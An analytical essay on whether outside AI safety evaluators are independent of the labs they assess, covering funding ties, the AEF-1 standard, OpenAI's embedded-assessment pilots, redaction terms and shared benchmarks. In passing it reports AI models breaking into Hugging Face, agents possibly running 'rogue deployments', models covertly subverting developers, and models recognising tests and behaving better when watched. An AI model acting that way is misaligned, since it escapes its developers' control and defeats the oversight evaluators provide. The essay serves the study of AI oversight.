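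Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company's technical staff in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no sign that these ties had influenced grants, but it overstated the problem by claiming that no mechanism existed to prevent such influence. Open Philanthropy's conflict-of-interest policy requires staff who investigate grants to disclose their conflicts. Lawyers then decide whether to inform the other approvers, bring in an independent reviewer or remove the person from the case. Such a policy can deal with an employee's conflict, but it does much less about a shareholding, which remains a potential conflict in every AI grant, whoever handles it.

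More Anthropic money may soon go to philanthropy. In January 2026, Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, without naming recipients. METR's rule would exclude a gift that the co-founders made or directed. A grant from an independent foundation that had earlier received their money is a harder case, and evaluators would benefit from deciding how to treat such grants before the money arrives.

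### A watchdog with an investor's money

SaferAI, an outside rater of companies, has a more direct connection to Anthropic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* identifies Tallinn as SaferAI's primary funder and reports that an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board and comments on the rating method. Anthropic consistently comes first in the ratings. The newsletter also found no published conflict-of-interest policy for SaferAI.

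SaferAI's defenders can point out that it has downgraded Anthropic three times, from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. The downgrades were public and presumably unwelcome, so they are decent evidence that the funder doesn't dictate scores. They are weaker evidence about how the companies rank, since every company's score could fall while Anthropic stayed on top. To test the ranking, someone with no connection to Anthropic could score the same documents by the same method and then by a different one, because the advice concerned the method.

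METR's defenders make a similar argument, pointing out that some of its findings have been unwelcome. In March 2026, for example, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. This is better evidence of skill and effort than of independence, because Anthropic had allowed METR to look for vulnerabilities and benefits from learning about those it can fix.

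### Friends, spouses and former colleagues

METR has disclosed some of its personal ties to AI companies, which are harder to trace than funding. Gyges quotes its statement that some staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of the companies' staff. Gyges praises METR's candour but argues that the rules for accountants would probably force it to recuse itself. Under those rules, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

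The most disputed tie involves the investigation into how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, the new member of the OpenAI foundation's board. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. On that timeline, the investigator was not married to a sitting board member during the investigation, and Curi cites no evidence that the marriage affected the findings. A fuller disclosure would also say when talks about the board seat began, since the prospect of a seat can matter as much as holding one.

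People also often move in the other direction, and an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. There is some support for the companies' defence that the field is small and close-knit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes an ecosystem with a few specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government agencies. METR adds that it has to compete with the companies for staff because it needs people who understand frontier research. An evaluator whose staff had no former colleagues at any AI company might well have nobody who could follow the company's argument.

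This explains why the ties exist, but it doesn't justify having someone with a close tie help write the conclusions. An evaluator could consult a former employee about how a company's training works and have others write the conclusions, much as an expert witness testifies in court but doesn't decide the case.

Bak-Coleman objects to the whole network rather than any one person. He describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and fund charities, charities that set up evaluators, and staff who move among all three. For example, Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer and was a founding adviser at Transluce. Page Hedley advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy and now heads Guidelight, another member of the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluator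 was called "Cleaner Futures".

The analogy is effective, but a network diagram can make weak and strong ties look alike. An evaluator who is negotiating a salary with the company under review has a far stronger reason to please it than someone who once advised a rival. Bak-Coleman's argument is stronger when he uses METR's own test, in which staff write down every potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them all would have materially less trust in the assessment. METR's staff currently have to imagine that outsider's reaction. A survey that showed the disclosures to real outsiders and asked them the same question would be cheap, and the results could count against either side.

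### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1, a standard and checklist for outside evaluations, is the main attempt to turn such judgements into rules. The AI Evaluator Forum published it in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, which has twelve member organisations. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the standard covers recusal, access to models, and pay that depends on the findings. METR and Transluce were among its early adopters, so the evaluators are largely writing their own rules.

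In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) raises objections of varying strength to the parts of AEF-1 that deal with conflicts of interest. He notes that nearly all of its 39 references are about AI and about a third are self-citations, although medicine has worked on the same problem for decades.

Section 2.2 requires an evaluator to be able to state that the "system provider", the company whose model is under evaluation, did not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Bak-Coleman points out that this leaves out the company's competitors. OpenAI could control the evaluator that assesses Anthropic, and Anthropic the one that assesses OpenAI, without breaking this section. Each company would then have a reason to be gentle in the hope that the other would be too, or to be harsh to damage a rival.

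A milder version may already exist. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, section 2.4(3) would require Goodfire to disclose it in an evaluation under AEF-1, but section 2.2 would allow the arrangement. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, as Bak-Coleman acknowledges, and a minority investor often has little. Still, OpenAI is giving inside access to a company in which its closest rival has invested, and readers of Goodfire's assessment should know whether Anthropic still holds its stake.

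When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write guidelines together, they count a panel member's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a product that competes with one under discussion. A member with such a tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. Applied to OpenAI, this rule would let Goodfire contribute technical findings while someone else decided what those findings meant for OpenAI's safety claims.

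The AI Evaluator Forum has since asked for more than section 2.2 does. Its September open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), says that frontier AI companies in general should not own or govern embedded evaluators. That includes competitors, though it is unclear whether a minority stake counts as owning. The letter also rules out other significant business with those companies, which might include Epoch AI's contracts, depending on their size.

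Section 2.4 requires an evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". Read broadly, this covers everything in the record described above, but the specific questions under it are narrower. The question in Section 2.4(5) is whether staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work" for the company or its direct competitors. Someone who left the company last month, finished a consulting job there last week or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no.

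Bak-Coleman gives three examples. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist omits his recent employment. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and OpenAI credits him as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. An evaluator on METR's October assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, while the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment.

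Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosures section of METR's own report. To its credit, METR disclosed the talks even though the specific question did not require it to, but the next evaluator to face the same question might not disclose such talks.

Scientific journals routinely ask about past ties. *PNAS*, a leading American journal, considers competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper relevant, and Bak-Coleman says every conflict policy he has read sets some period of this kind. A 48-month rule would have covered Cunningham's former job and Hewitt's consulting. Covering the job talks would take a separate question about the future. Adding both would take a few lines, and the field's small size is no reason to leave them out, because having to disclose a tie doesn't stop anyone from working.

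Family is harder to define. Bak-Coleman imagines a man who founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares, and leaves to start an evaluator funded by their father's charity. The father has also invested in the company, and the sister offers her brother a job while he is evaluating it. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the checklist would catch any of this. An honest person would surely disclose it under the general clause, so the example shows the limits of checklists better than it shows what AEF-1 permits. But specific questions are useful because people overlook their own conflicts, and "Does a close relative hold shares in the company?" would be easy to add.

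Bak-Coleman's more important objection is that an evaluator can comply with AEF-1 while its donors hold undisclosed stakes in the companies it evaluates. Good Ventures' reported shares and Tallinn's investment are both such stakes, and readers have had to learn of them from newsletters and posts on X. An evaluator can't always know what a donor owns, so a workable rule would require it to ask its largest donors each year and publish their answers, including any refusals.

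## Finding out who controls access, evidence and publication

An evaluator that takes no money from a company, and has no donor who owns its shares, may still need the company's permission to examine its models and publish the results. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, companies mostly grant deep access through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment.

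In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from some of its contracts with evaluators, which required them to submit their work to the company and get its written approval before publishing. The contracts classed the outputs of unreleased models, anything an evaluator discovered by using them, and the contract terms themselves as confidential, so evaluators could not freely tell readers what they had agreed to. OpenAI said it reviewed publications to protect confidential information and check facts, and METR, Apollo Research and Irregular all published work after such reviews. But their readers could not tell what, if anything, a review had removed. In a survey, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it also had the final say on evaluators' content in its system cards.

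### Seven questions about an agreement

Anyone judging an outside evaluation should try to answer seven questions about the agreement behind it:

1. Who decides what the evaluator examines? A company can steer an evaluator towards subjects on which it expects to do well.
2. Who picks the evidence? An evaluator who can search all the logs may find an incident that the company missed. One who receives a selection of logs can judge only the selection.
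3. Can employees talk to the evaluator without a manager's approval?
4. Who can redact the report, and on what grounds? A right to remove trade secrets is much narrower than a right to remove anything that isn't public.
5. May the evaluator say that something is missing, and how much it mattered?
6. Who can end the arrangement early, and would the public find out?
7. Does the evaluator hope for more access later?

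The answers can go into a dependency map, a table listing each check, what it needs, who supplies it and who can withdraw it. Evaluators now publish more of their terms than they did in 2025, so a reader can often answer most of the questions without seeing the contract.

### The pledges and the pilots

In September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would host embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Then, on September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access."

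Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators wanted this. Until recently, they often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. The problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so such a test could not have caught it. A model can also do harm while only the company's own staff are using it, and the risk often depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. A short external test can reveal little about either. Before the pilot described below, Apollo Research had three days to test a nearly final version of GPT-6 Astra.

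On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. Two of them published their own accounts of the terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) compares all four organisations.

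| Evaluator | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), then OpenAI's monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within that run; the monitoring assessment has only preliminary agreement |
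| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations work | Six weeks on site from early December; one public report, with no results on internal-only models |

This is much more than three days with a nearly final model, but it isn't what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz is glad the pilots exist, since nobody forced OpenAI to hold them, but points out that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a company spokesperson replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the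 details.

Outside evaluators need employee-like access to the company, but they also need the freedom to write about what they find. Employees usually can't publish what they see, and their employer can dismiss them.

### Scope and evidence

METR has the most freedom in choosing what to look for. It can set its own priorities and revise its searches and experiments as it learns more, using saved versions of the model, training transcripts and the company's records of misaligned behaviour. But its first assessment covers only the largest training run. That is a sensible place to start, though it leaves out problems in any other run.

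Transluce will see a selection of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, a large number of transcripts from earlier runs, and a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Other evaluators should copy this publication term because, although the company still controls the evidence, readers can see how it used that control.

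Apollo Research is assessing four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. By December 4, less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo had said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), the limits may leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it. If so, a final report of "no subversion found" would be weak evidence that there was none. Readers would again need to know the miss rate, which here is the chance that Apollo would miss subversion with the access it had.

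Goodfire's arrangement is different because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and was turned down, which suggests that Goodfire is not desperate for OpenAI's money. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it should count as help with an internal evaluation, not as a separate layer of accountability, unless Goodfire publishes findings that OpenAI did not select.

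### What employees can tell an evaluator

Documents often leave out what everyone in an office knows. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". She said that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None has access to Slack, where OpenAI's employees message one another.

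Apollo Research can talk to employees on a list that OpenAI has approved. If anyone else at the company approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. That helps an evaluator who knows whom to ask for, but it does little for an engineer who has noticed something worrying and wants to mention it without a manager finding out. An evaluator would learn most from this kind of person.

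Apollo can't publish what OpenAI staff tell it unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI provides a formal attestation, an official confirmation that the information is correct. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for two weeks in October. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs if it has access to them. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions.

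There is a reasonable case for attestation, since one employee may be mistaken or out of date, and a formal statement makes the company answerable if it is false. But OpenAI decides whether to attest after it has learned what the employee said. It might also work out who said it, since few people know about any given system. A better rule would let an evaluator publish a claim, labelled as unconfirmed, if two employees had made it separately and the company had had a chance to reply. Newspapers routinely work in roughly this way.

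Employees at OpenAI already had reason to be careful. Within weeks of Altman's pledge, the company dismissed three safety researchers accused of sharing information with outsiders, including METR. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gave their account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies.

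The letter presents OpenAI's side only through the accusations that the three reject. They deny leaking details of new, harder-to-monitor model designs to The Information, a technology news site, and say the article damaged their own work. They also deny dealing with outside parties beyond what their jobs required. They write that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, so the company was developing its policies as it went along, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Jasmine Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, and reported the problem within minutes of opening a sensitive message by accident. The three had also heard rumours about a board-level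 memo, which OpenAI had never raised with them.

This account is detailed and plausible, but it comes from people with an obvious interest in it and can't establish whether any of them broke a rule. A company that holds dangerous technology has good reason to punish leaks. But the effect on evaluators doesn't depend on who is right. Korbak and colleagues say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Even an employee who believes OpenAI's version has learned that a mistake in dealing with an evaluator can end a career, and will probably say less in the next interview.

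The three asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The approved list and the attestation rule make this clearer, but they also ensure that management knows about almost every useful conversation.

### What an evaluator can publish

Publication terms improved between 2025 and 2026. Transluce has editorial control of its report. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask for redactions, but Transluce can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Apollo Research has similar rights, which it calls "meta-transparency" and regards as an essential part of the pilot.

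The permitted grounds for redaction differ somewhat between Apollo and Transluce. Under Apollo's terms, as quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely for being unfavourable. Transluce's announcement refers to intellectual property and "other non-public information", which could cover most of a report because nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. Apollo's wording is better, but a company can usually find a confidentiality reason to remove an embarrassing paragraph. Someone who can read the paragraph and doesn't work for the company should judge whether that reason is genuine.

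Transluce takes disputes to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings, which is valuable because executives cannot keep the worst ones from their own directors. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving boards the unredacted version too. But the committee belongs to the organisation under assessment, so outsiders still have to trust one part of it to check another. The three dismissed researchers addressed their letter to the same committee.

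A more serious limit is that Transluce can't publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The main argument for embedded assessments was that some of the worst risks appear before a model is released. If Transluce examined such a model and found that it deceives its users far more often than the public models do, the public report could not include the result. It is also unclear whether Transluce could say that the unpublished result had changed its mind. A compromise would be to let evaluators publish their overall conclusion, without technical details, after a fixed delay.

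OpenAI's protocols also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period is a wait before someone can move from an evaluator to the company it evaluated, or the other way. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends such periods in both directions. Readers need to know how long a period lasts, whether it covers both directions and whether the company can waive it. A ban on starting work may also leave people free to negotiate, so someone could agree a salary with a company while assessing it and take up the job a year later.

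### When the evaluator hopes to come back

METR was unusually frank about this pressure in its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. For the pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it, which METR calls a meaningful improvement on some of its earlier arrangements.

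METR also offered each company a silent exit. Until a company had approved any non-public information for the report, it could withdraw for any reason without the public knowing. METR says that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected both its decision to offer silent exit and smaller choices. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

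METR stands by its conclusions, including that AI agents inside the companies plausibly could have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission). A captured evaluator would be unlikely to publish that. Leaving out weak claims is normally good practice, but a claim can be hard to defend because the company withheld the evidence for it, and an evaluator who wants to be invited back has another reason to drop it. METR's admission is credible because it had little to gain from admitting any of this. METR doesn't indicate how large the effect was, and may not know.

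METR was under pressure without anyone threatening it, because it planned to run a similar process in late 2026 and needed the companies to agree. Transluce is in a similar position. Its six weeks will end around the middle of January and it hopes to begin a larger assessment soon afterwards, so it will probably be writing up the first assessment while negotiating the second. Agreeing on both assessments at the start, on terms that OpenAI couldn't change after reading the first report, would have removed most of this pressure.

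### What readers can infer from a gap

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out an argument that shows why the right to disclose redactions is useful. Suppose many companies have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each can either prove its score or stay silent. If every company stayed silent, readers would assume each had the average score, 50, so companies above 50 would do better by publishing. The silent companies would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish too, then those above 12.5, and so on, until only a company with a score of 0 had nothing to gain from publishing. Silence "unravels" because readers assume the worst about any company that stays silent.

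Something similar can happen with redactions. If readers know that a company has removed evidence, and assume that the evidence was bad, the company has a reason to leave in whatever it safely can. If they don't know, it can remove a bad result without raising suspicion. A short notice that evidence is missing can therefore change what a company removes, even if the notice reveals nothing about the contents.

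The argument is weaker when some companies have a good excuse for silence. Suppose that half of them can't publish their scores for genuine security reasons, whatever the scores are. A company that is free to publish will do so only if its score is higher than the average that readers assume for silent companies. Call this cutoff x. The silent group consists of the half with an excuse, who average 50, and those of the other half who score below x, who average x/2:

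x = (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (x/100) × (x/2)) / (0.5 + 0.5 × (x/100)), so x ≈ 41

The unravelling stops at a score of 41. A company that scores 10 can stay silent along with those that have good excuses, and readers will treat it as only slightly worse than average. If only a tenth of the companies had an excuse, the cutoff would fall to about 24, so a neutral person who rejected false claims of secrecy would make readers think considerably worse of companies that stayed silent.

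AI companies have many legitimate secrets, so a redaction alone is fairly weak evidence of bad news. Readers learn much more when the evaluator can say whether the missing material would make them more worried. Apollo and Transluce can at least explain how redactions affected their conclusions, and METR was free to disclose the extent of Anthropic's redactions in October.

Readers also need to know when there is a gap, and silent exit prevents this entirely. If five companies had joined METR's pilot and the one with the worst results had left, the published report could have looked much the same as it does now. The report's redaction statement has a similar but smaller weakness, because METR mentioned only the redactions it subjectively judged highly relevant to its conclusions. Letting an evaluator announce that a company has withdrawn, without giving a reason, would affect a company only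 if it withdrew. Some companies might still refuse to join on these terms, and METR may have been right to accept silent exit to get a first pilot started, but that reason becomes weaker each time the exercise is repeated.

Another gap is that Transluce can list the requests OpenAI declined but can't request records it doesn't know exist. The argument also assumes that readers penalize a company for withholding information. Many people read only the headline of a safety report, and a company whose customers and investors don't care about redactions has little reason to avoid them.

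### Proposed remedies

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, is the most systematic plan for embedded assessments. It sets out seven design choices: what an assessment covers, how evaluators gather information, how long it lasts, when it takes place, what terms the evaluators work under, what they disclose and where they can take a concern. It recommends that companies begin now with at least three subjects: monitoring of AI agents used inside the company, the security controls and permissions that apply to those agents, and model alignment. Assessments should be continuous, and evaluators should publish detailed reports at least every quarter.

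OpenAI's pilots cover alignment well and monitoring in part, but none of the four appears to be mainly about controls or permissions. Six weeks is also far short of continuous assessment. A company that knows when the evaluators will arrive and leave can postpone anything awkward until they have gone. Continuous assessment removes that opportunity, but it might also make the evaluator more dependent on the company, because an organisation with a permanent team on site has more to lose if the company ends the arrangement. A fixed term of two or three years, with public notice if it ends early, would reduce that risk.

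Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims that the developer makes. This is useful because a claim such as "models have not attempted subversion during internal use" can turn out to be false, and "we lacked the access to tell" is a clear result that an evaluator can publish. But a company may avoid making claims about its weakest areas, so someone else needs to be able to add claims to the list. Apollo Research presents the principles as a minimum and warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Its own pilot has already run into the first of these problems.

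The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter is mostly about who is fit to be an evaluator, and sets conditions on ownership and outside business. It appears to be the letter, supported by neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that The News International described in *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). The letter was well timed. It came out within a week of Altman's pledge and two months before OpenAI announced its terms, when evaluators could still have refused to take part unless the companies met common conditions. An evaluator who negotiates alone has to worry that the company will choose someone less demanding.

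*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) instead aims to show how much confidence an assessment deserves. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly describes a particular system. AAL-1 matches best practice at the time of publication, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for all frontier AI. AAL-2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of risks across the company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

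No single level on this scale describes the pilots at OpenAI. Parts of them probably go beyond AAL-1 in depth of access, but they fall short of AAL-2 in breadth because each covers a narrow subject and none looks at the company as a whole. A single label could hide this, so an evaluator who uses the levels should rate access, reliance on the company and breadth separately. The scale is most useful as a warning that none of the assessments companies host today can rule out deliberate concealment, which did more damage than any accident in the earlier calculation.

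*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes an expiry condition for every conclusion, since a finding can become misleading within days or weeks when a company changes its models. OpenAI may have replaced the models Transluce sees in December by the time anyone reads Transluce's report on them. An auditor can state in one sentence which model versions and safeguards a conclusion covers, and doesn't need the company's permission unless the versions are secret.

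These proposals agree on a good deal, including deep access, detailed publication and protection from the company's influence. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Four of the eight people who wrote GovAI's paper also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, as did employees of Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. These writers know the subject better than almost anyone, but they have worked with the same few companies and may well have grown used to the same restrictions. Before adopting the proposed terms, a company's board or a regulator could ask people who inspect banks or nuclear plants which ones they would refuse to work under.

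## Testing for shared methods, reused results and shared AI tools

An outside evaluator and a watchdog can have different funders, staff and contracts and still make the same mistake because they relied on the same document, test questions or AI model. Donor lists and access agreements won't reveal this overlap, so someone has to examine how each organization reached its conclusion.

### Scorecards built on company documents

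Watchdogs without inside access mostly work from what companies publish. The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The institute's staff collect the evidence, seven outside experts assign the grades, and the overall score is the average of the six areas. Most of the evidence is the companies' own system cards, papers, policies and posts, along with answers to a 35-question survey. The institute acknowledges it can't verify individual claims and "must assume official reports are truthful".

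Some of the index's evidence comes from journalists and outside benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Its grades on safety frameworks also draw on indicators and evidence from SaferAI, although the index's own panel does the scoring. If SaferAI misread a company's policy, the index could repeat the mistake, and readers might take the agreement between the two watchdogs as confirmation.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index depends even more on company statements. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and the researchers wrote the other six from public documents. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI earned one point on the first 29 questions, which cover training data and computing. It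 earned that point for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can opt out, based on an article by OpenAI.

Scoring companies on what they disclose is a reasonable way to measure transparency, but a false disclosure can earn the same point as a true one. Treating a high score as a separate check on a company's safety therefore means counting the company's own statements twice.

### How far a grade would move

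Reviewers can test a scorecard for this dependency by labeling each piece of evidence with who produced it. They can then recalculate the grade twice, once without the company's own statements and once assuming that some of them are false.

The Stanford index is easy to recalculate because each disclosure is worth one point. IBM came first with 95 points. If a tenth of its credited disclosures were false, it would lose 9.5 points and still come first. Without any company statements, almost every score would be close to zero.

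Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts in. After the researchers sent out their initial scores, companies clarified or corrected their disclosures, and the average score rose by 9.71 points to 40.69. Nearly a quarter of the final average came from this stage, and AI21 Labs gained 19 of its 66 points during it.

The AI Safety Index is harder to recalculate, because its experts may weight the indicators within an area as they like. But each area counts for a sixth of the overall score, so an error in one area's grade changes the overall score by a sixth of that error. Anthropic leads with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28. The table shows what the effect would be if Anthropic's statements had made some of its grades too high. The five areas are all except "current harms", which draws heavily on outside benchmarks.

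| Error in Anthropic's grades | Corrected overall score | Letter grade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.66 | C+ |
| One area too high by a full grade | 2.49 | C+ |
| Five areas too high by half a grade | 2.24 | C |
| Five areas too high by a full grade | 1.83 | C− |

One badly misleading document would leave Anthropic in first place, but a modest exaggeration across five areas would put it just below OpenAI if OpenAI had not exaggerated too. The letter grades change more easily than the ranking. Google DeepMind's score of 2.01 earns a C, and losing about a tenth of a grade point in one area would lower it to a C−.

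Missing statements may matter more than false ones. The four companies that did not answer the survey hold the bottom four places. xAI answered for earlier editions but not this one, and it fell from fourth to seventh. Careless companies may be less likely to answer surveys, or the experts may have given lower grades where they had less to read. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice.

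Ranking the companies on current harms alone roughly shows how much company documents affect the order. Anthropic stays first, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind tied behind it, but Meta falls from fourth to below the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Good paperwork alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the top of the ranking. This is only a partial test, because the current harms category also covers matters such as privacy and military use, which are judged partly on company statements.

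### Shared benchmarks and company-chosen models

Evaluators who run their own tests often choose the same ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, expects most outside evaluators to begin by surveying public benchmarks. Its guide, *Best Practice*, points out that some evaluation software comes with many of these already installed. Using them saves money, but evaluators who follow the advice may end up running the same questions on the same software. The scorecards overlap too, because the Stanford centre that produces the transparency index also runs two of the benchmarks that the AI Safety Index uses.

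A model whose training data included a benchmark's questions may do better on them than on new ones. Every evaluator who uses the benchmark will then get an inflated result, and repeating the test won't correct this. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

An evaluator can check whether a model was trained on a benchmark's public questions by writing new questions of the same kind and keeping them private. Suppose the model answers 90% of the public questions correctly but only 75% of the new ones. The new questions might be harder, so the evaluator should also give both sets to a model trained before the benchmark existed. If that older model does equally well on both, the 15-point gap probably comes from training on the public questions.

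Evaluators can also share a mistake about which model they are testing. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) assessed a flagship model chosen by each company, and the researchers could not confirm that it was the company's most significant one. Companies chose again in 2025, this time in consultation with the researchers. Evaluators who test a model before its release have a similar problem, because the company may change it afterwards. They can run a fixed set of prompts during the evaluation and again after the release, through an ordinary customer account. A large difference in the responses would mean that they had tested a different model from the one the public uses. This check costs very little, but it can't be done for models that only the company's staff use.

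### Models that recognise tests

Models can still recognise a new, private test as a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises earlier research in which leading models distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use well above chance. Models that mention being tested also often behave more safely, but it is less clear how much recognising a test changes their behaviour. In one experiment, adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, but an experiment on open-weight models, which anyone can download, found at most small effects on their answers.

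Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the situations it treats as real and never in those it treats as tests, and that it recognises nine tests out of ten. An evaluator will then see misbehaviour in about 0.2% of test runs. Ten evaluators with different funders will all find about the same rate, and their agreement will look like strong evidence. Test recognition is therefore a common cause of error in their results, and it weakens every check that relies on how a model behaves in a test.

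A common way to measure how often models recognise tests is to search their written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports such a search of 3,000 outputs from each of six open-weight models, using prompts from a single benchmark. For every model, at least 93.9% of the outputs showed no sign of awareness. This is only mildly reassuring, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The share of outputs that mention a test is best treated as a minimum estimate of how often the model recognises one.

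A stronger method is to compare how often the same misbehaviour appears in test runs and in a random sample of real conversations, with personal details removed. If it appeared in 0.2% of test runs and 2% of real conversations, the tests would be understating the problem tenfold. But the companies hold most of these records, and Wan and colleagues found that usage is one of the subjects they are least open about. Rare behaviour also requires very large samples. If something happens once in 10,000 conversations, an evaluator needs about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

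### AI graders that make the same mistakes

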